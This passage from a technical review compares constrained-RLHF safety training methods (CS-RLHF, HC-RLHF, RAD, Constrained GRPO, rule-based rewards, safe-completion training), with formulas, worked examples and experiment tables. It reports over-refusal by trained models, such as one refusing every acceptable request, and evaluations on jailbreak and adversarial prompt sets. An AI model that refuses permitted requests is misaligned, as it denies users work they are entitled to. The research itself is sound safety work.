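with a fixed λ and the usual KL penalty. J_C is still an average over all replies. The costs −5, −5 and +9 would incur no penalty at a limit of zero, so this objective does not prevent offsetting. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that it enforces safety only in expectation. They chose not to constrain every reply because they expected training against the worst violation to be brittle.

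Their cost model is a classifier whose output runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), which limits how much a very safe reply can offset an unsafe one. But replies scored at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95 still average 0.35, which is within a limit of 0.5.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the fixed penalty. If λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the best policy for the penalised objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative reward. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ must be twice as large. For rewards between 0 and 10 and λ = 30, the theorem allows an average cost of up to 0.33 above the limit, which is a third of the cost scale.

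A larger λ tightens the bound but can reduce helpfulness. With λ = 30, all the trained model's replies to ordinary and jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) fell in the safe region, but many had low reward scores. With λ varying between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. Pandit and colleagues chose a fixed value by trial and error.

They apply a stricter rule when the model is in use. The model writes ten replies, and the program picks the one with the highest r − λ · max(c − d, 0). This penalty applies to each reply separately, so safe replies can't offset a harmful one. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected replies safe and 73 helpful. When the program selected from Safe RLHF's replies in the same way, the expert judged 49 safe and 76 helpful.

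#### The criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model

Safe RLHF trains its cost model partly on comparisons between replies, including pairs in which both are harmless. Pandit and colleagues argue that this can push a harmless reply's cost above zero just because annotators ranked another reply as safer. A prompt with K replies has K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels.

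In one example, a very safe reply has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators always rank a second safe reply as more harmful. The comparisons push the second reply's cost up, while its safe label pushes it down. With about five replies to the prompt, the two effects balance when the second reply's cost is +0.1, which is on the harmful side.

This calculation counts each label once per reply. The published Safe RLHF loss includes both replies' labels in every comparison, so the second reply has one label term for each comparison, which puts the balance at −0.45, on the safe side. The argument therefore doesn't show a flaw in the loss that Dai and colleagues used.

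Pandit and colleagues also tested the Safe RLHF cost model and found that it marked many safe replies as unsafe. One such reply merely told a novelist to call a locksmith, and they attribute its unsafe score to the model's sensitivity to words such as "lockpick". On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, the model caught all 534 unsafe replies but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. Their own classifier, trained on the same data, correctly labelled 526 of the unsafe replies and 444 of the safe ones.

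Those figures give the Safe RLHF cost model an accuracy of 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues measured 84% to 96% over their three rounds. Peng and colleagues also found that the first-round cost model accepted 91% of Safe RLHF's replies, which is inconsistent with its rejecting almost everything. A misplaced threshold or a different input format could explain the discrepancy, because either could make the model classify nearly all replies as harmful.

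Safe-or-unsafe labels also don't show which of two harmful replies is worse, a weakness that Dai and colleagues found in a plain classifier and that the replacement classifier shares.

Pandit and colleagues trained policies with each combination of the classifier and the fixed penalty to separate their effects. Human evaluators judged the policies' replies to prompts from the paper's own test set.

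| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Each change helped on its own, and the two together helped much more than the sum of their separate effects. The scale of the scores may explain this. A cost between 0 and 1 penalizes the policy far less than one that can reach 10 or more, so multiplier settings suited to the old cost model may have been too weak for the new one.

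In a larger human comparison on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF in 59% of pairings on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. The gap was wider on 120 new jailbreak prompts, where 106 CS-RLHF replies counted as safe against 22 for Safe RLHF, but the judge was the same cost model used to train the CS-RLHF policy.

### A safety test that can reject the model

RePO and CS-RLHF both return whatever policy training produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test that can reject the trained policy. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on the Seldonian framework of Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017).

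In that framework, the user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with g ≤ 0 meaning acceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The designer must then build an algorithm a that satisfies

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data given to the algorithm. The probability refers to the random choice of data, so δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution. It does not limit how often that solution misbehaves.

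Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. The algorithm could change a patient's dosing policy only if there was high enough confidence that dangerously low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and three to six months of data were enough to find safe improvements. A similar algorithm without this condition often returned harmful policies, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

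HC-RLHF applies the framework to language models in three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set.
2. Train a candidate model on the first set, under a cost limit stricter than the real one.
3. Have the candidate answer the held-out prompts, and compute an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the developer can keep the old model.

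The bound comes from Student's t-test:

U = mean cost + t · s / √m,

where m is the number of held-out replies, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on δ. For δ = 0.1 and a large m, t is about 1.28. Suppose the held-out costs are −5, −5 and +9 in equal proportions, so the mean is −0.33 and s is 6.6. With 300 replies, U = −0.33 + 1.28 × 6.6 / 17.3 = +0.16. The bound is above zero, so the algorithm rejects the model. With 4,000 replies, the number in the main experiments, U = −0.33 + 0.13 = −0.20, and the model passes.

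More data removes the uncertainty about the average, but a third of the replies are still harmful. The test makes the original limit statistically reliable, but it still allows safe replies to offset harmful ones in the average.

The training limit in step 2 helps reduce offsetting. It requires the mean plus K standard deviations to be within the limit, where K depends on the batch size and the size of the safety set. This margin allows for a model looking safer on data that training has used many times. With 128 replies per batch and 4,000 held-out prompts, K is about 0.5. The example then has a pessimistic cost of −0.33 + 0.5 × 6.6 = +3.0, well above the limit, so training would lower its cost or narrow the spread. But K shrinks as the batches and the safety set grow, which weakens the pressure against extreme costs.

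The t-test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for thousands of replies unless a few extreme costs dominate. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but requires a known range for the costs. If the costs lie between −20 and 20, the margin for 4,000 replies is 0.68 instead of 0.13, and passing the test in the example would take about 16,600 replies.

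#### What the confidence level covers

With δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF returns a model above the limit in at most 10% of runs. The share of returned models that are unsafe can be higher. If training produced only unsafe candidates, up to 10% of them could pass, and every returned model would be unsafe. The 10% bound applies to only a single test. If a developer trained five candidates that were all just above the limit and tested each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 41%.

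The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score on prompts like those in the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer holds if users start asking different questions or find new ways to phrase harmful ones. It also does not cover harmful replies that the cost model accepts, and neither do the other three methods.

Another problem with HC-RLHF is that its cost model has an arbitrary zero point, because Chittepu and colleagues trained it only on comparisons. Shifting every cost by the same amount could turn a pass into a failure.

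#### Results

Chittepu and colleagues used HC-RLHF to train Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on human preferences from the BeaverTails dataset. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' responses to 100 new prompts with those of models trained with Safe RLHF. For the Llama model, HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. The Qwen2.5-3B results were similar. HC-RLHF showed no sign of reducing helpfulness, but the Llama model's harmlessness lead is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

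They also ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test and was within the limit on a large separate dataset. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, so the result is consistent with the guarantee but is only a weak test of it. Because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment also couldn't show whether the safety test rejects unsafe candidates.

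With Llama-3.2-3B, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met the stricter limits of −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD compares the full range of a policy's costs, rather than the average, with that of a reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning.

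The comparison uses first-order stochastic dominance. It sorts each policy's replies by cost and counts the new policy as safer if its cost is no higher than the reference policy's at every rank. Equivalently, the new policy is no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given cost.

Suppose the reference policy's costs are 0, 4 and 8. A new policy with costs −1, 2 and 7 is safer at every rank. A policy with costs −5, −5 and 9 is not, because its worst reply is worse than the reference's worst. Its average cost is much lower, but under dominance that does not make up for the worst reply.

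Spectral risk measures summarise such a list in one number, a weighted average of the sorted costs with weights that never decrease towards the harmful end. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% gives conditional value at risk (CVaR). The table shows how the choice of weights changes the verdict. It uses the worst third instead of the worst 10% because there are only three replies.

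| Measure | Reference: 0, 4, 8 | New policy: −5, −5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| Weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Worst third only | 8.0 | 9.0 |

If one policy dominates another, it is at least as safe on every spectral risk measure. A developer who enforced dominance would not have to choose the weights.

#### What RAD enforces

Exact dominance is difficult to train for, so RAD instead requires the average improvement across ranks to be at least κ. The improvement at each rank is how far the new policy's cost is below the reference's, or zero if the new cost is higher. For the costs −5, −5 and 9, the improvements are 5, 9 and 0, which average 4.7. This policy would satisfy the condition for κ = 4 even though its worst reply is more harmful than the reference's.

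With equal weights, the substitute therefore also permits offsetting. It is even looser than a limit on the average, which at least includes the deterioration. Chittepu and colleagues note that the substitute alone doesn't certify dominance. They prove that the chosen risk measure falls by at least κ minus the total deterioration, and report that this deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges.

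Unequal weights give more protection. If only the worst third counts, the example shows no improvement and fails for any positive κ. But RAD still pools the replies to all prompts before sorting them, so a policy could become more harmful on one prompt and less harmful on another without changing the sorted list.

Because RAD compares two policies, adding a constant to every cost does not change its constraint. This avoids HC-RLHF's problem with the zero point, although the share of "safe" replies in RAD's evaluation still depends on where zero is set.

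To train the policy, the program estimates both sets of sorted costs from samples and matches them using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. A smoothing term makes the result differentiable. In addition to its usual reward, each reply then gets a bonus for every cost in the new policy's sorted list that is at least as high as its own.

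#### Seven weightings, and their price

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails with seven weightings, running each three times. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a comparable limit of −10. The table shows the share of replies that the cost model scored as safe and the results of comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged which reply was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

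| Weighting | Safe replies | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, for comparison | 93% | – | – |
| Equal | 92 ± 5% | 38% | 40% |
| Near the 90th percentile only | 88 ± 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Linear increase | 94 ± 3% | 34% | 29% |
| Wang (a formula from insurance) | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| Power curve | 96 ± 1% | 30% | 21% |
| Exponential curve | 96 ± 1% | 28% | 20% |

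The paper describes RAD's share of safe replies as consistently higher than Safe RLHF's, but two of RAD's seven weightings had a lower mean than Safe RLHF. Equal weights gave no clear benefit on either test, as expected, because that condition ignores deterioration. On HarmBench, only the power and exponential weightings led by a large margin compared with the variation between runs.

The CVaR policy is the clearest example of why the average can mislead. It had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's policy, but a larger share of its replies were safe and its worst 10% were less harmful. On the reward model's measure of helpfulness, the CVaR, 90th-percentile and linear versions lost to Safe RLHF more often than they won, while the other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

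The constraint may not explain all of these differences. RAD used a simpler training algorithm without a value network, while the Safe RLHF runs trained one alongside the policy. Running Safe RLHF with RAD's algorithm and its own original limit on the average would separate the effect of the constraint from that of the algorithm.

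## Constrained GRPO: two ways a safety limit can fail to reach the policy

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use the value networks, or critics, that Safe RLHF trains alongside its policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a variant of PPO for training models on mathematics, and it is now widely used. Two papers from 2026 add cost limits to GRPO, and both find that a multiplier can rise steadily without affecting the policy as intended.

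### Scoring each reply against its group

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies and the program scores them. The advantage of reply i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

PPO's clipped update then applies this advantage to every token of the reply. The group's mean replaces the value network, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

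Suppose four answers to a problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one answer scores 1, its advantage is +1.73 and the others have −0.58. If all four answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong scores, the standard deviation measures how much the answers disagree. It is largest when half the answers are right. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation biases training, because it weights prompts differently depending on their difficulty. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantages are called "unscaled" below.

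### Several scores, one standard deviation

The obvious way to add a cost limit is to compute r − λc for each reply and standardise the result within the group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that each multiplier then changes the weight of every other term. Let σⱼ be the standard deviation of term j within the group, and σ_S that of the combined score. The advantage is the same as if the program had standardised each term separately and given it a weight of

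λⱼ · σⱼ / σ_S,

with a minus sign for costs and λ = 1 for the reward. Since σ_S depends on all the multipliers, changing one of them changes all the weights.

Suppose a robot must reach a goal without touching lava or running low on battery. A group contains eight attempts, one for each combination of success or failure on the three criteria. The term for each criterion is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across the group.

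| Lava multiplier | Battery multiplier | Weight on goal | Weight on lava | Weight on battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Quadrupling the lava multiplier raises the weight on lava by only 63%, and cuts the weights on the goal and the battery by 59%.

Within this one group, the division changes only the size of the update, because the three weights stay in the ratio 1:4:1. The distortion appears when training combines many groups. In a group where no attempt touches lava or runs low on battery, only the goal reward varies, so its weight is 1 however large the multipliers are. In the group of eight, the weight on lava levels off near 1 as its multiplier grows. Raising the multiplier further hardly increases the effect of safety relative to what the policy learns from groups without violations.

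Constrained GRPO, the method Girgis and colleagues propose, standardises each term first and then combines the results, using the multipliers themselves as the weights. It also rescales the weights on the reward and the costs so that they add up to 1. Raising one weight still lowers the others, but the amount no longer depends on the group.

The paper acknowledges that this update doesn't exactly follow the original Lagrangian. For example, standardising magnifies rare violations. If one attempt in 16 breaks a rule, its standardised cost is 3.9, but if eight do, the standardised cost of each violation is 1. The multiplier also becomes a weight on standardised scores, so it no longer measures the extra reward from permitting one more unit of cost.

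Work on fixed weights had already found related problems. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO with several rewards favours whichever reward varies most, and its method also standardises each reward separately. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two replies and two right-or-wrong rewards. If one reply earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. The paper's method, also called GDPO, gives it twice the advantage for earning both as for earning one.

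### Three tests of Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues first used a 10 × 10 grid in which a fifth of the squares were lava and the robot had to stop to recharge. They set a limit of 0.01 on the rate of each violation and ran each method with five random seeds. Constrained GRPO let both rates rise towards the limit, which left the policy more freedom to reach the goal. Combining the terms before standardising pushed both rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. In a test with fixed weights, the policy trained with the combined terms avoided lava almost completely at a lava weight of 0.01, whereas the policy trained with Constrained GRPO changed gradually as the weight increased.

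The driving test used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The objective rewarded progress, comfort and similar qualities. The constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of cases. The table shows results on the difficult scenes of the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. The overall score is zero for any scene where the car breaks a major rule. The other measures come from real scenes.

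| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, overall score as reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Limits, combine first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Limits, standardise first (Constrained GRPO) | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
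| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Constrained GRPO had the best overall score on real scenes, and PPO with multipliers had the best on synthetic ones. But PPO needed a second 3-billion-parameter model as its value network. Constrained GRPO missed all three 99% targets on these scenes, though it came within 0.1 points of the one for direction.

When the program combined the terms first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the car still left the area too often. Progress kept increasing even though its multiplier was close to zero, probably because progress gets full weight in groups without violations, however small its multiplier is.

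For the mathematics test, Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The objective was to keep answers short, with correctness as a constraint. Two more constraints required 99% of answers to have the right format and to be valid integers. The table gives the share of correct answers on test problems.

| Model size | Required in training | Combine first | Constrained GRPO | GDPO, no limits | PPO with multipliers |
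|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 62.9% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 76.8% | 89.1% |

The largest model wrote about 120 tokens per answer when the program combined the terms first, and 257 with Constrained GRPO. The shorter answers were less often correct, which the constraint was supposed to prevent. Girgis and colleagues report that the policies met their limits on the training problems and describe the drop on test problems as small. But for the 3-billion-parameter model, Constrained GRPO fell ten points short. Girgis and colleagues also warn that if one limit is impossible to meet, progress on the others may stop.

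### A multiplier that cancels out

Girgis and colleagues' constraints were mostly simple yes-or-no checks. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, used another neural network to score harm, which made a second failure possible. The policy was Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images and text. Han allowed it to give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful prompts and to refuse at most 10% of benign ones. The limit on refusals prevents the policy from becoming safe by refusing everything.

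The scorer was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that Han used without further training. It estimates the probability p that a reply gives real help with a harmful request. The basic reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − p, and the penalty is λp, so the total is

r = 1 − (1 + λ)p.

Suppose four replies to a harmful prompt have harm scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
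|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total reward, λ = 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Total reward, λ = 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −3.5 |
| Standardised advantage, λ = 0 | +0.97 | +0.65 | 0 | −1.62 |
| Standardised advantage, λ = 4 | +0.97 | +0.65 | 0 | −1.62 |
| Unscaled advantage, λ = 0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unscaled advantage, λ = 4 | +1.5 | +1.0 | 0 | −2.5 |

Raising λ from 0 to 4 makes both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation five times as large, so the factor 1 + λ cancels and the policy receives the same update. In Han's runs with standard GRPO, the harm multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 while the estimated harm stayed above the limit. The trained policies gave harmful replies to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% for policies trained without a limit.

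Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch does not solve the problem, because a larger λ then mainly shrinks the advantages on benign prompts. Leaving the advantages unscaled keeps the factor 1 + λ, and so does standardising reward and cost separately, as Constrained GRPO does. The evidence for unscaled advantages is mixed. When Liu and colleagues removed division by the standard deviation on a tool-calling task, the model learned to make correct calls but did not reliably learn the required format.

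*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) proposes Safety-GRPO, which appears to have the same flaw. Its reward is −λc, which the program standardises within each group. With a single constraint, any positive λ gives practically the same advantages, so λ can switch the penalty on or off but can't adjust its strength. The paper reports no safety experiment that would show whether this matters in practice.

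### A biased scorer changes the limit

Even if the multiplier reaches the policy, it may enforce the wrong limit. A scorer used to choose between replies only has to rank them correctly. But the multiplier rises or falls depending on whether the average score is above d, so the average must also match the true rate of harm or refusal.

Let b be the scorer's bias, meaning its average score minus the true rate. When the multiplier stops changing, there are three possibilities:

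- **Interior:** λ is between zero and its maximum. The average score equals d, so the true rate is d − b.
- **Inactive:** λ is zero. The true rate is at or below d − b, and the limit has no effect.
- **Saturated:** λ is at its maximum. The true rate is at or above d − b, and the maximum determines the result instead of the limit.

Han's scorer ranked harmful replies well but overestimated refusals. On benign training prompts, its average refusal probability was 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02, a bias of +0.16. With that bias, even a policy that never refused would score about 0.16 and appear to exceed the limit of 0.10. The multiplier could settle only at a true refusal rate of 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which is impossible.

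The multiplier therefore keeps rising. Each of Han's updates adds half the excess, so an average score of 0.18 raises λ by 0.04 per update, or 3.2 over the 80 updates of a run. In one run λ reached 2.8, well below the cap of 10. This put strong pressure on the policy not to refuse, although it refused only about 2% of benign requests. The pressure also weakened the effect of the harm limit.

Han tested the three outcomes by distorting the scores of Jev, a commercial model that estimates probabilities, without changing how it ranked replies. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 turns 0.2 into 0.62, and both multipliers rose to the cap. Cubing each probability turns 0.2 into 0.008, and the harm multiplier soon fell back to zero. Harm on test prompts was then 12.2%, compared with 7.5% when the scores were undistorted. Each distortion led to the predicted outcome with all three random seeds.

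### Correcting the average without losing the ranking

A fitted curve can correct the biases by converting raw scores into realistic probabilities. An AI judge labels about 200 training replies for each question, and isotonic regression finds the best curve that never decreases. This reduced both biases to about 0.01. The replies should come from throughout a training run, because the scorer's bias on harm changes as the policy changes.

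The penalty and the multiplier update use the corrected scores, but the basic reward uses the raw ones. An isotonic curve has flat steps, so it can give different replies the same score and hide which is better. When Han used corrected Jev scores in the basic reward too, harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0%.

The table shows averages over three seeds. Han measured harm on 1,037 adversarial prompts and over-refusal on 100 benign queries that merely look risky.

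| Advantages | Limits | Harmful replies | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | None | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Constrained GRPO | Uncalibrated | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Constrained GRPO | Calibrated | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Unscaled | None | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| Unscaled | Uncalibrated | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Unscaled | Calibrated | 6.1% | 4.0% |

With calibrated limits, Constrained GRPO had a lower harm rate than standard GRPO in every seed. The gain was largest when the harmful request was in the image, where the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.1%. On HADES, a separate set of image attacks, it fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. Over-refusal rose by about three queries in 100, which is consistent with removing the false pressure against refusals. On a larger pool of 400 benign queries, over-refusal was only 1–2%.

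Simply instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests also reduced its harm rate, to 5.0%, but it then refused 25% of the 100 benign queries. Calibrated training reached similar safety with far fewer needless refusals.

The AI judge that supplied the calibration labels also judged the test replies, so the labels and the test judgments could share errors. Two checks reduce this concern. With unscaled advantages, labels from a different model gave nearly the same harm rate (6.6% instead of 6.1%). In an audit, one person labelled 200 replies, and projecting those labels onto all the models kept the models in the same order.

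A limit of 10% in training did not produce a 10% rate in testing, partly because Han had selected training prompts on which the original model gave both harmful and acceptable replies. Tightening the limit still lowered the test rate. With Jev as the scorer, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave test rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% in one seed, though the 5% run ended before its multiplier had settled.

The main results come from a model with only 2 billion parameters. Han also tried an 8-billion-parameter model that already met the harm limit. The calibrated multipliers stayed inactive, as they should, but the uncalibrated ones raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

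### SafeDojo: the same method for a robot arm

*SafeDojo* applies Constrained GRPO to robots. A video model simulates the results of 16 possible movement sequences, so the robot doesn't have to risk collisions while it learns. One network scores progress on the task and another predicts contact with obstacles.

In simulation, the robot completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, an earlier method with a safety constraint. With obstacles in positions not used in training, the two methods were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On real robots the rates were 70% and 36%, but with only ten trials for each of five tasks.

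The multiplier's starting value strongly affected the safe success rate. On one task, starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 gave rates of 38%, 58% and 26%. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, which left little time to correct a bad starting value.

The cost in SafeDojo is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities in a movement sequence, with a limit of 0.2. At the selected checkpoint, the cost averaged 0.10, yet the robot hit an obstacle in about 27% of simulated episodes with the training layout (calculated from the published results for each task). The paper acknowledges that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not show that the robot meets a safety limit in use. This cost isn't a collision rate, so a developer who wanted to cap collisions at a given rate would first have to measure how the two are related.

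## Safe-completion training: a commercial model rewarded for both helpfulness and safety

In August 2025, OpenAI published safe-completion training, the method it had used for GPT-5. The method aims to make replies as helpful as a safety policy allows, which is similar to the aim of Safe RLHF and Constrained GRPO. Those two start from a stated limit on harm, whereas safe-completion training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score and uses the product as the reward, with no numerical limit or Lagrange multiplier. Earlier commercial models switched between the two scores or added them.

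### Llama 2: switching between two reward models

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2, a family of open models, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Both scored replies from 0 to 1. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the reward for a reply was its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe replies, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty.

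Under this rule, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on a tagged prompt, so a bare refusal gets the highest reward if the safety model scores it highest. On other prompts, once the safety score reaches 0.15, raising it further doesn't increase the reward. The threshold resembles a loose safety limit on each reply. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all unsafe replies. The other 45% would have earned their full helpfulness score on an untagged prompt.

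The switch also makes the reward jump. Suppose a reply to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14, which is its reward. If a small change raises the safety score to 0.16, its reward becomes its helpfulness score instead. The reward rises sharply if that score is 0.90, but falls if it is 0.05, even though the reply became safer.

### Rule-based rewards: adding a score for following rules

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that adds the two signals. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used it since the launch of GPT-4. A language model acting as a grader checks each reply against simple statements, such as whether it contains an apology or criticises the user. The grader's probabilities, and combinations of them, become features φᵢ. The total reward is

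R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness.

To set the weights wᵢ, researchers write rules that rank combinations of these statements for each type of request. A language model then writes four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the program minimises the average of

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply)).

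This hinge loss is zero when the better reply's total score is at least one point higher. If R_helpful gives a dangerous answer 3 points and a polite refusal 1 point, the rules must give the refusal at least 3 more points than the dangerous answer. Each type of request has about 20 weights, so the fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. Researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to refine the grader's instructions.

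The reward is a weighted sum whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains, and training never checks the rate of harm against a limit. The rules can also add or remove only a limited amount of reward, because each feature is a probability, while R_helpful has no upper limit. A harmful reply with a high enough R_helpful score would still outscore a safe one.

Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

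| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of acceptable requests. An earlier run with human labels refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparison data, which contained too few examples of annotators ranking refusals of safe requests low.

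### From judging the request to judging the reply

Both methods sort prompts before scoring replies. That works poorly for dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a firing circuit for pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to either comply or refuse, answered a neutral technical question with full specifications. It refused when the same question was reworded to sound slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the specifications even when the question was neutral, but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

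OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model was to refuse if a user asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or if the prompt closely resembled such a request. The new test is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can now answer a question about car thieves' tactics with a broad overview of well-known methods. The one exception is when a user states a clear intent to cause harm. The model should then refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

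Training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. The supervised stage builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o1 and o3:

1. The program adds the relevant safety policy to a prompt and tells a reasoning model to consult it before answering.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, discards unsafe answers.
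4. The policy network learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompt, without the added policy text.

Under deliberative alignment, the model chose between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues gave the model three options: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

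### The reward: helpfulness times safety

In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score the final answer to each prompt. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline or minor ones. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

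r = h · s.

Let the cost be c = 1 − s. The formula then becomes

r = h − h · c,

which looks like the penalised reward r − λc from primal-dual training, except that the price of a unit of cost is the reply's own helpfulness score. This price can't exceed 1, and it doesn't rise when violations become common.

Suppose a dual-use prompt has four possible replies. The last column shows an ordinary penalty with λ = 2 for comparison.

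| Reply | h | s | h · s | h − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
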